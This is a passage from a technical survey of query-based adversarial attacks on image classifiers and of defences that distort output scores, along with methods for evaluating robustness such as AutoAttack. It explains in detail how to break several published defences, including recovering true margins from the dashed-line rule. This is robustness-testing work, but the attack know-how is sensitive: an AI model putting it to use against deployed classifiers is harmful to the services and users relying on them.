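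*Sign-OPT* (2019) reduces this to one query by checking only whether the distance rises or falls. The attacker turns the direction slightly and tests the point at the old boundary distance. If the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction. *ADBA* (2024) similarly compares two candidate directions by looking for a distance at which only one gives a wrong label, without locating either boundary exactly.

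*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) uses no gradient estimates. Like the Square Attack, it relies on the fact that $L_\infty$ perturbations do the most harm near the corners of the box, so it considers only directions whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$.

1. Start with a vector of ones and no known boundary distance.
2. Flip the signs in one block of the vector. The first block is the whole vector, followed by halves, quarters and so on.
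3. Query the new direction at the best distance so far. If the label is right, discard the direction.
4. If the label is wrong, run a binary search for the new, shorter distance and keep the direction.

Suppose the best direction so far for the linear classifier is $(1,1)$, where the boundary is at distance 1. Flipping the first sign gives $(-1,1)$. The label at distance 1 is wrong, and a binary search finds the boundary at 1/3. Flipping the second sign as well gives $(-1,-1)$. The score at distance 1/3 is then 4/3, so the label is still correct and the attacker discards this direction after one query.

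RayS has no step size to tune. It assumes that neighbouring entries of the direction vector should mostly share a sign, and that if the point at the best distance found so far is correctly classified along a new direction, no closer point along that direction is misclassified. The search can stop at a direction that no single flip improves, even if several flips together would.

SurFree saves queries by searching over only one angle. It takes the plane through the original image, the current boundary point and one random direction, and assumes that the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line. The point on that line nearest the original then lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current boundary point. The attacker searches this circle by varying the angle, measured at the original, between the current boundary point and a new point. If the new point at 30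 degrees still gets a wrong label, it is 13% closer to the original than the current boundary point.

Maho and colleagues tested SurFree on a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. After 500 queries, it had found an adversarial example within an $L_2$ distance of 10 for 44% of images, compared with 13% for HopSkipJump. Some of this advantage comes from drawing its random directions from image-like patterns, whereas HopSkipJump used raw pixels. When SurFree also used raw pixels, its mean distance after 1,000 queries rose from 10.22 to 17.20. Gradient estimates are more useful when more queries are available. After 10,000 queries, QEBA, which estimates gradients among low-frequency patterns, had a mean distance of 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree.

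### From smallest perturbation to error rate

These attacks report the smallest perturbation they found because distance is what they minimise. One run per image then gives an error rate for every $\epsilon$ in the same norm. If the classifier's clean accuracy is $a$, and the attack found a perturbation no larger than $\epsilon$ for a share $s(\epsilon)$ of the correctly classified images, then

$$\text{error at }\epsilon = 1-a\,\big(1-s(\epsilon)\big).$$

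Chen and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with 50,000 queries per image and succeeded on 11.0% of images at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3. The network's clean accuracy is about 98.4%, so its robust accuracy is at most $0.984\times0.89$, or about 87.6%, and its robust error is at least 12.4%.

A median distance gives only one point on this curve. After 1,000 queries on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump's median $L_\infty$ distance was 0.023, so its success rate at 8/255 (about 0.031) was at least 50%. On the full curve, the rate is around 70%, a level the Boundary Attack reached only after 20,000 queries. As with any attack, the error rate at each $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on the adversarial risk. An evaluator interested in a single $\epsilon$ can save queries by stopping once the distance falls below it.

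### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly improved the search over directions. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents ARS-OPT, which converges faster, and a variant that also uses gradients from substitute models. It reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a model based on CLIP, a network trained on captioned images.

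*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses targeted attacks, where most directions never reach the target class. It takes an image of that class, varies it by rotation, cropping, noise or colour changes, and uses the signs of its difference from the image being attacked as a direction. It tests each candidate direction with one query, then uses RayS to refine the first one that works. The table gives success rates within 5,000 queries, with an adversarially trained network in the last column and undefended networks in the others.

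| Attack | CIFAR-10, any wrong class, $\epsilon=0.01$ | ImageNet, any wrong class, 0.03 | CIFAR-10, random target, 0.03 | ImageNet, random target, 0.2 | Robust CIFAR-10, random target, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 6.1% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 39.7% | 19.2% | 51.8% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| BounceAttack (2024) | 46.3% | 20.1% | 69.5% | 29.0% | 1.3% |
| RayS | 54.1% | 93.4% | 38.9% | 0.0% | not reported |
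| GuidedRay | 56.6% | 93.9% | 81.0% | 40.2% | 5.7% |

In untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as success, GuidedRay barely improves on RayS, which dates from 2020. Its advantage is in targeted attacks, but the perturbation limit for those on ImageNet is 0.2, or 51 steps on the 8-bit scale, which is far more than usual.

HopSkipJump's 19.2% on ImageNet is hard to reconcile with its original results, in which more than half of the images had an adversarial example within 0.017 after 5,000 queries. The networks differ, but a gap this large may also come from how Yuan and colleagues ran HopSkipJump. For example, they may have used its $L_2$ version.

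The 5.7% on the robust network is weak evidence about its adversarial risk. An attack often can't reach a randomly chosen class even when it can reach another wrong class, and the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies more than half of its images at 8/255 when any wrong class counts. Yuan and colleagues also didn't run a gradient-based attack on the robust networks, so their results don't show how many reachable targets GuidedRay missed.

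Some systems return only text. For these, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a loss from the similarity between the decoded text and the original transcription. In the pilot, however, none of the nine pages met the strict threshold for success.

### What labels add for an evaluator who has scores

Labels can be computed from scores, so a label-only attack has no information that a score-based attack lacks. It can still succeed where a particular score-based attack fails, because it is unaffected by any distortion of the scores that leaves the predictions unchanged. Brendel and colleagues showed this on defensive distillation, a defence that makes the logits so large that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack needed perturbations only about 8% larger in $L_2$ norm on the distilled network than on the undefended one.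 But attacks that use the logits instead of the probabilities also break this defence, so an evaluator with the logits wouldn't have needed a label-only attack.

The starting point probably matters more. PGD and most score-based attacks begin inside the perturbation set, where a defence may have made the scores flat or misleading. A label-only attack approaches from outside the set and uses only the position of the decision boundary. Chen and Gu report that RayS lowered robust accuracy by up to 28% compared with PGD on several defences published shortly before their paper. This is good evidence that PGD had missed adversarial examples, though a score-based attack such as the Square Attack might also have found them.

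The gap between label-only and score-based attacks is smaller on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, reduced accuracy to about 87.6%, and the Square Attack, which uses scores, reduced it to 88.25%. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point, so the two attacks were about equally strong.

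Label-only attacks are less reliable against randomised models, because one misleading label can send a binary search into the wrong half of the interval. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to such models. An evaluator who has access to scores can average them over repeated queries instead.

For a deterministic model with available logits, a label-only attack is therefore worth running on a few hundred images as a check after gradient-based and score-based attacks. If it finds nothing new, the evaluator learns little, because label-only attacks are usually weaker for the same number of queries. The attack is more informative when the deployed system will return only labels, because it then shows how many queries an outside attacker would need.

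## Testing defences with gradient-free attacks

Uesato and colleagues built their SPSA attack to test defences. They took five defences from 2017, measured each one's accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used, and then attacked it again with a method suited to that defence. Accuracy collapsed in four cases, but only two of these collapses were due to SPSA.

| Defence | Images and limit | Accuracy, earlier kind of attack | Accuracy, new attack | New attack |
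|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | SPSA |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole system |
| Random resizing | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | Gradient attack averaged over the randomness |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% (PGD) | 51% | SPSA |

Each test used 1,000 images, except for the 100 used on PixelDefend, whose 10% therefore has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

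The JPEG defence compresses an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Compression rounds numbers, so the system has no useful gradient. Its designers had built adversarial examples on the network without compression and then passed them to the full system, which left accuracy at 15%. SPSA queried the full system instead and reduced accuracy to zero.

An attacker can also adapt a gradient attack to get past compression. Carlini and colleagues recommend backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for steps of this kind. The attacker applies the real compression when computing the output, but computes the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. This works when the compressed image is close to the original.

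PixelDefend changes each colour value by up to 16 steps before classifying an image, to raise the likelihood that a generative model assigns to the picture. The strongest attack its designers had tried was a single gradient step on the undefended network. SPSA needed no gradient through the long clean-up computation. (Uesato and colleagues used a faster version of the clean-up than the original, so the exact figures might differ.)

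They also tested the generative model as a detector that rejects unlikely images. With a threshold that rejected 1% of natural images, it caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples from ordinary PGD. When they added the image's likelihood to the attack loss, so that PGD searched for images that were both misclassified and likely, the detector caught none of the resulting examples.

The guided denoiser had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks whose authors did not know which defence they faced. But a denoiser followed by a classifier is a longer differentiable network, so PGD could attack both together. In a 2014 experiment on MNIST, adding a denoiser of this kind had already made the system easier to attack for someone who knew about the denoiser.

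Random resizing came second in the same competition, in combination with a form of adversarial training. The defence resizes and pads each image by random amounts before classifying it. Its designers had attacked the average prediction over 21 fixed resizing patterns, but a change that works for 21 patterns may fail on others. Uesato and colleagues minimised the expected margin over all the patterns,

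$$\min_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_r\big[f(x';r)\big],$$

where $r$ is the random choice of pattern and $f$ is the margin. They drew a new pattern at each step and followed its gradient. Over many steps, the differences between patterns tend to cancel, and what remains is a change that works for most of them.

On the adversarially trained network, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD, missing about 42 images that PGD broke. Only 0.2% of images, or about two in 1,000, withstood PGD but not SPSA, so the two attacks together left about 46.8% accuracy. Uesato and colleagues also compared the final margins image by image and found that the two attacks had reached similar values for almost every image.

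### When the gradient-free attack does better

On a model with useful gradients, SPSA estimates the gradient that PGD computes exactly, so it should break very few images that PGD misses. If both attacks search the same perturbation set, the share of images that only SPSA breaks is a lower bound on the model's obscurity to PGD.

When a large share of the images are broken only by the gradient-free attack, the usual explanation is gradient masking, but PGD may also have had too few steps or a bad attack loss. Carlini and colleagues advise looking at these images to see whether they have anything in common and why PGD missed them.

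The comparison has to be image by image. If PGD breaks images 1 to 500 in a set of 1,000 and a gradient-free attack breaks images 301 to 700, PGD has the higher success rate, 50% against 40%, but it has missed 200 images with known adversarial examples. A few such misses are normal, since a second run of PGD from new random starts would usually break a few more images too. The 0.2% that Uesato and colleagues found is no sign of masking, since it is less than the 0.46 percentage points that Gowal and colleagues later gained on a similar network just by changing the attack loss.

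A model may still mask its gradients even if the gradient-free attack does worse than the gradient-based one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images have adversarial examples, but PGD finds them for only 600 because of masking. A gradient-free attack with a small budget succeeds on 500 images, all of which PGD had already broken. The obscurity to PGD is 0.30, but the comparison doesn't reveal it because the gradient-free attack is too weak.

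An evaluator can check whether a gradient-free attack has a large enough budget by running it with the same budget on an undefended network. SPSA with 256 directions per step left an undefended ImageNet network with 29% accuracy, so failing to beat PGD with that budget would mean little. Uesato and colleagues' result on the adversarially trained network is better evidence, because SPSA had reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0% with far fewer queries than they allowed against the trained one.

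PGD and SPSA both fail on some models. If the JPEG system returned only a label, for example, PGD would have no gradient to use and SPSA would measure a slope of zero almost everywhere, so comparing their results would reveal nothing.

### Noise in the inputs or outputs

Many defences make gradient-free attacks fail without removing adversarial examples. For example, a randomised defence may add noise to the image, the values inside the network or the logits, so the same image gets a different score each time.

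An attack that estimates slopes divides the difference between two noisy scores by $2\delta$. If each score has a random error with standard deviation 0.1 and $\delta=0.01$, the error in the slope has a standard deviation of about 7. Averaging 100 queries at each point reduces this to about 0.7. Increasing $\delta$ to 0.1 does the same without extra queries, as long as the margin is close to linear over that distance.

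Random search keeps the candidate with the lowest margin measured so far. When the scores are noisy, that record is partly luck, so the search may reject a better candidate whose measured margin is higher. The attacker can average several queries for each candidate, or measure the current best again instead of relying on its old score.

*Random Logit Scaling* gives success rates for the Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at $\epsilon=0.05$. The attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The last column is for a version of the attack that averages 25 queries for each candidate.

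| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Square Attack | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | – |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.78 points | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.44 points | 79.0% | 94.9% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.44 points | 66.2% | 87.2% |
| Noise inside the network | 0.64 points | 70.9% | 84.9% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 62.5% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 43.1% | 75.7% |

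Averaging removes most of the protection that input noise gave, but more averaging doesn't always help the attack. With 100 queries per candidate, the success rate against the weaker input noise fell to 83.7%, probably because the attack could try fewer candidates.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a simple check for randomised defences. The evaluator fixes the randomness to a single value and attacks the resulting deterministic model. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. Once it works, the evaluator can bring the randomness back gradually and watch how the success rate changes.

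### Random logit scaling

The last two rows of the table are for the paper's own defence, which multiplies all the logits by a random positive factor $m$, drawn afresh for each query. This never changes the predicted class, so there is no loss of accuracy. But the attacker sees $m$ times the true margin and can't tell whether a low value comes from a better candidate or from a small $m$.

This badly affects random search. Suppose $m$ is uniform between 0.5 and 1,000. After 100 queries on images with similar margins, the lowest $m$ so far is typically about 10, and the search has stored the score from that query as its best. A new candidate with a 10% lower margin beats this score only if its $m$ is below about 11.1, a probability of 1.1%. A candidate with a 5% higher margin beats it with a probability of 0.9%. The search therefore accepts good and bad candidates at almost the same rate.

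The attack can still detect when it reaches a misclassified image, because the label changes. This probably explains why the successful attacks on a protected ImageNet network needed only 14 queries on average. The Square Attack's starting stripes and first large squares changed the labels of the easy images, and the search made little progress on the others.

*Random Logit Scaling* reports only one adaptive attack against its own defence, which averages over repeated queries. Averaging raised success to between 62% and 76% with 25 to 100 queries per candidate. An attacker who uses the DLR loss needs only one query per candidate, because that loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits and so the random scaling adds no noise to it. The paper's threat model lets the attacker see the scaled logits, so the attacker can compute this loss. The reported success rates are therefore likely to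 be well below what an informed attacker could achieve.

If the service returned probabilities instead, the attacker could compute this loss only when the smaller probabilities had not rounded to zero. With factors of up to 1,000, they usually would round to zero, and honest users would then see 100% confidence for nearly every image.

### Reshaping the margin

Other defences change the scores by a fixed rule. A 2022 defence called AAA, short for "Adversarial Attack on Attackers", divides the range of margins into intervals. Its linear version reverses the slope inside each interval. With intervals of length 6, a true margin of 5 is reported as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin sees the reported margin rise and abandons that direction. An attacker who knows the rule can look for higher reported margins instead, so AAA also has a version based on a sine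 curve, which has both rising and falling stretches.

Two papers from 2026 use the same idea to break the sine version. The attacker searches for lower margins until several candidates in a row fail, then for higher margins until that fails too, and keeps alternating. *Random Logit Scaling* calls this the Pendulum attack. It raised the Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 81.4%, but also raised the average number of queries per success from 115 to 2,946.

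Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, report the other attack of this kind and propose a rule to resist it. Their rule also uses intervals of length 6, but each interval has two lines. If $u$ is the distance of the true margin above the bottom of its interval, the returned value is either $1.8+0.7u$ or $1.8-0.3u$ above the bottom. The choice alternates between narrow stripes of $u$, each 0.12 wide. As the true margin falls, the returned margin jumps up and down:

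| True margin | Returned margin |
|---|---|
| 2.94 | 3.86 |
| 2.82 | 0.95 |
| 2.70 | 3.69 |
| 2.58 | 1.03 |

Once the search has accepted the image with a true margin of 2.82, every better image in the interval looks worse. It can escape only by jumping straight to a misclassified image. Searching upwards fails for a similar reason on the other line.

Fu and colleagues prove that a standard random search is very unlikely to succeed, even with unlimited queries, if the starting margin is at least one interval and no single step changes it much. For a random version of the rule, with steps that change the margin by less than 0.5, the probability of success is at most $0.5^{11}$, or about 0.05%. In practice, the standard Square Attack broke 27.7% of the images on a protected WideResNet. The proof's conditions may not have held for these images, because some probably start with small margins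 and the attack's early steps are large.

They tried four versions of the Square Attack, with 2,500 queries per image and $\epsilon=0.05$. These are the accuracies on 1,000 ImageNet images that the WideResNet had classified correctly:

| Version of the attack | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
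| Sometimes accepts worse candidates | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Simulated annealing accepts worse candidates often at first and rarely later. It lowered the dashed-line defence's accuracy more than any other attack tested, to 60.9%, which Fu and colleagues treat as the defence's worst case. But the same attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy only to 58.1%, while the standard attack lowered it to 1.6%. Because simulated annealing was weak even against an undefended network, the 60.9% doesn't show that the defence is strong.

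An attacker can also undo the rule directly. In the lowest interval, a returned margin above 1.8 can come only from the upper line and one below 1.8 only from the lower line, so the attacker can tell which line produced it and solve for $u$. A returned 0.95 gives $u=(1.8-0.95)/0.3\approx2.8$, and a returned 3.69 gives $u=(3.69-1.8)/0.7=2.7$. The same method works in every other interval and for the random version. An attacker who knows the rule's two constants can therefore recover the true margin from each query and run the standard Square Attack as if there were no defence. None of the four versions that Fu and colleagues tested does this.

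### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's own gradients to choose misleading scores. For each query, the defence computes how every logit responds to every input value. It then searches for probabilities that keep the predicted class, stay fairly close to the true ones, and make the margin appear to fall in a direction that is as wrong as possible. The defence is deterministic, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query.

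With 1,000 queries per image, the $L_\infty$ Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and from 97.9% to 33.8% on an ImageNet vision transformer. Javeri and colleagues explain the drop by the angle $\theta$ between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the scores. A small random step appears to help the attack but actually hurts it, or the reverse, with probability $\theta/180°$.

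The measured angles seem too small to explain the whole effect. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed between about 25 and 28 degrees during the attack. At 28 degrees, the attacker misjudges 16% of small steps, and a small step along the false gradient still makes 88% as much progress as one along the true gradient. That should slow attacks but not stop most of them. The returned scores may also jump between neighbouring images, since the defence solves a separate optimisation problem for each query.

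On the vision transformer, Javeri and colleagues' two adaptive attacks succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images. The weaker one averages the results of ten queries per candidate, which can't help against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same input, and leaves fewer queries for the search. The other is the Pendulum attack, designed for AAA. The plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.8%. If all three used the same $L_\infty$ limit, both adaptive attacks did worse than the plain one, so their results are weak evidence of what an attack designed for this defence could do.

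### Protecting a system that only answers queries

Random logit scaling, the dashed-line rule and gradient confusion all leave the predicted class unchanged for every input, so the protected system has the same adversarial examples as the original network and the same adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss. The WideResNet experiment gives a lower bound on that risk. Without the defence, the standard attack broke 98.4% of the images, and those adversarial examples also fool the protected system, so its true accuracy under attack is at most 1.6%. At least 70.7 percentage points of the 72.3% accuracy measured under the standard attack are therefore due to obscurity.

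(Noise in the input or inside the network is different, because it can change the predicted class. It can therefore change the risk, in either direction. Popovic and colleagues' noisy network turned out to be less robust than the same network without noise.)

These defences may still be useful to a company that runs a classifier as an online service. Its attackers may have no access to the network, and the company may reasonably want to force them to make more queries. Extra queries cost money and make an attacker easier to spot, since a service can look for long series of similar images. Carlini and colleagues accept that the purpose of a defence should determine how people test it. They contrast a spam filter whose attackers can't see the model with the vision system of a self-driving car, where the worst case matters. For the online service, the right measure is how often an attacker succeeds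 with a given number of queries.

That measure has to cover everything such an attacker could do, including label-only attacks. Both *Random Logit Scaling* and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these work equally well with or without the defence. *Random Logit Scaling* argues that label-only attacks need many more queries, but in tests by Yuan and colleagues, RayS broke 93.4% of images on an undefended ImageNet network within 5,000 queries at $\epsilon=0.03$. Even with 10,000 queries and a limit of 0.05, the Square Attack broke only 48.5% on the ImageNet network with random scaling. The two networks may differ in robustness, but an attacker facing random scaling would probably do better by ignoring the scores.

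None of these defences can protect a service better than returning the label alone, because an attacker can always ignore the scores. They make sense only when users need scores, and the distortion makes those scores less useful. Random scaling raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. Gradient confusion moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others on ImageNet.

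The defender also can't count on keeping the method secret. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. A defence may keep a small secret, such as a new random number for each query, if it is easy to replace and queries don't reveal it. A fixed random vector added to the output doesn't meet these conditions, because an attacker can work it out and subtract it. The constants of the dashed-line rule are also fixed, and an attacker could probably estimate them by plotting the returned margins for a series of gradually changing images.

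### Adaptive evaluation

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by an evaluator who knows how that defence works. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. Researchers developed existing attacks and their default settings on existing defences, so there is a good chance that these attacks will work badly on a new one. Uesato and colleagues adapted their attacks to the guided denoiser and random resizing without a new algorithm, just by including the whole defence in the attack.

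In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. Attempts to evaluate the 2026 defences adaptively also fell short. The evaluators borrowed attacks that suited other defences, or used one that barely worked on an undefended network, and they left out attacks that follow directly from the defence's formula.

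Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on models known to be weak, including ones built to be broken. They also advise evaluators to ask why existing attacks fail on the defence and to design the new attack around the answer. Existing attacks fail on random logit scaling because the scale of the logits is unreliable, which suggests using a loss that ignores scale.

Testing defences is slow and can never be finished, because a defence is robust only if no attack succeeds, and nobody can try every attack. Much of the time goes on preparation. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to publish their code and trained models. They report that the team that re-examined a set of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. A tool from 2021 automates part of the search for adaptive attacks. According to Fu and colleagues, however, most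 successful adaptive attacks still assume full access to the model, and few people have studied adaptive ones that use only queries. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

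## Combining attacks and reporting the result

Few evaluators have time to design a new attack for every defence. They can, however, run several existing attacks on the same images and count an image as broken if any of them breaks it. An adversarial example proves a failure whichever attack found it, so the combined error is still a lower bound on adversarial risk. For attacks $f_1,\dots,f_K$ and $n$ test images, under the 0-1 loss,

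$$\max_k\hat L(\theta,f_k)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_k\,\ell\big(m_\theta(f_k(\theta,x_i,y_i)),y_i\big)\;\le\;L(\theta),$$

where all three quantities refer to those $n$ images. The left side is the error under the best single attack, and the middle takes the worst result for each image.

Suppose three attacks try to break the same five images:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Any attack |
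|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | broken | – | broken |
| 2 | broken | – | – | broken |
| 3 | – | broken | – | broken |
| 4 | – | – | broken | broken |
| 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The true robust accuracy is at most 20%, and it could be zero, since image 5 may have an adversarial example that all three attacks missed. C is the weakest attack, but including it lowers the combined accuracy by 20 percentage points. Averaging the three accuracies would give 67%, a looser upper bound than A or B gives alone.

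The combined figure is low because the attacks fail on different images. If B had broken images 1 and 2, as A did, and C had broken image 1, their separate scores would not change but the combined accuracy would be 60%. Ten restarts of PGD share the same loss, step rule and reliance on gradients, so a defence that stops one run often stops the rest. An attack that works differently is more likely to break the remaining images, even if it's weaker overall. To save time, the evaluator can run the attacks in sequence and give each one only the images that are still unbroken.

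### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that work in different ways:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations;
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image;
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), with 100 iterations for each of the same number of target classes;
- the Square Attack, with one run of up to 5,000 queries.

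FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, instead of maximizing the loss within a fixed limit. It treats the boundary between the true class and the target class as flat near the current point and uses this approximation to choose its next step. The evaluator counts the result as a success only if the change is no larger than $\epsilon$.

None of the four attacks needs tuning for a new defence. For PGD, the main obstacle to this was the step size. With a fixed step, the loss stops rising after a few iterations unless the step is extremely small, and extremely small steps don't lead to better results either. APGD therefore starts with large steps and halves them at checkpoints where too few recent steps have raised the loss or the best loss has stalled. (A stalled loss counts only if the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged.) The first step size is $2\epsilon$,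 the full width of the $L_\infty$ box. Each iteration combines three quarters of the usual projected gradient step with one quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87 and 93. (The formula gives one more, at 99, which comes too late to matter.)

At $\epsilon=8/255$, APGD's step size can shrink from 16 levels on the 8-bit scale to an eighth of a level. The evaluator chooses only the number of iterations, and the checkpoints scale with it, so a longer run also explores for longer before it reduces its step size. Croce and Hein found that APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with any of seven fixed step sizes on four standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, for every run length from 25 to 1,000 iterations. In their larger test on 43 networks, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 to 37 networks, depending on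 the loss. The exceptions were mainly networks with masked gradients, where a constant step size of $2\epsilon$ worked best.

### The test on published defences

AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of the 49 deterministic models, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining deterministic model, AutoAttack measured 52.84%, while the model's designers had reported 52.81% using 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

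These are the robust accuracies, in per cent, for five of the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Defence 1 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| Defence 2 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.50 |
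| Defence 3 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |
| Defence 4 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.90 |

Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one of these networks. On defence 3, whose clean accuracy is 79.28%, FAB found no adversarial examples, while the Square Attack did better than either version of APGD. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable and never fell more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any network. Combining all four attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.24 points more than the best single attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues, and by 2.17 points more on defence 4. Most of the benefit of combining attacks therefore comes from not having to know in advance which one will work.

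One MNIST network has a certified robust accuracy of 93.32%, which limits how many adversarial examples AutoAttack could have missed. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. APGD on cross-entropy alone reduced accuracy to 95.32%, so it missed them for at least 1.36%. But this network came from a training method designed to make certification easy, and AutoAttack may miss more on others. The Square Attack was the best single attack on this network and on the other eight MNIST networks, though it tied on one of those eight.

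For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step and kept a Square Attack change only if it lowered the average margin over 20 runs of the network. They left FAB out of the combination because it stops at the decision boundary, where a little randomness can undo the misclassification. Robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure in seven of nine cases.

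They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Because its settings are fixed and public, designers can adjust a defence until AutoAttack fails against it, which may increase the defence's obscurity without making it more robust. A defence that scores well on AutoAttack therefore still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lets anyone download many of them. The example in its instructions is a CIFAR-10 network with 59.53% robust accuracy at 8/255, the best that Croce and Hein tested at that limit in 2020. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and it restricts the kinds of defence that may enter, to keep out those that only make gradients useless.

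By 2024 the scores were much higher. Among ten leading CIFAR-10 networks that Xie and colleagues took from the leaderboard that year, the best had 71.10% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.27% on clean images. For ImageNet at 4/255, Djilani and colleagues list a Swin-L transformer first, with 59.56%, compared with 27.6% for the one ImageNet network tested at this limit in 2020. These standings date from 2024, and newer submissions may have overtaken both leaders.

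### Faster and stronger combinations

AutoAttack uses up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries per image, so several groups have tried to get the same result with less computation. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) record which starting directions led to successful attacks in the first round and choose similar ones in later rounds. They also stop attacking the images whose loss remains lowest and use the saved iterations on the others. The abandoned images are counted as robust, so the measured error is still a lower bound on the adversarial risk. On nearly 50 defences, they report lower robust accuracy than earlier methods with about a tenth of the iterations.

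Xie and colleagues built a single attack, PMA, on the probability margin. In the 100-step version they recommend, the first 25 steps only lower the true class's probability, and the rest maximise the gap between the probabilities of the strongest wrong class and the true one. On 29 leading networks, PMA took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time and left accuracy within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's result. PMA+, which combines PMA with the targeted version of APGD, took a quarter of AutoAttack's time and left accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack did on all 29 networks. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, that difference is 2 to 15 more misclassified images.

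PMA+ isn't a safe replacement for AutoAttack on an unfamiliar defence, though. Both of its parts rely on gradients, and all 29 networks had been adversarially trained, which usually leaves gradients useful. PMA+ could miss many adversarial examples on a network like defence 3, where the Square Attack beat APGD by 12 points.

To see how much AutoAttack had missed, Xie and colleagues added attacks one at a time until they had 17. On nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, the final accuracy was only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. On the tenth, which mixes two classifiers, it was 0.99 points lower. New general-purpose attacks therefore add little on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but they may still add more on unusual designs.

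### A million images

In a much larger test, the same group used PMA to attack the five leading ImageNet classifiers on a million captioned photographs from the web. The photographs have no ImageNet labels, so the group counted a classifier as robust on a photograph if the attack failed to change its prediction. By this measure, the classifiers scored above 59% on ImageNet's own images but below 19% on the web photographs, and their ranking changed.

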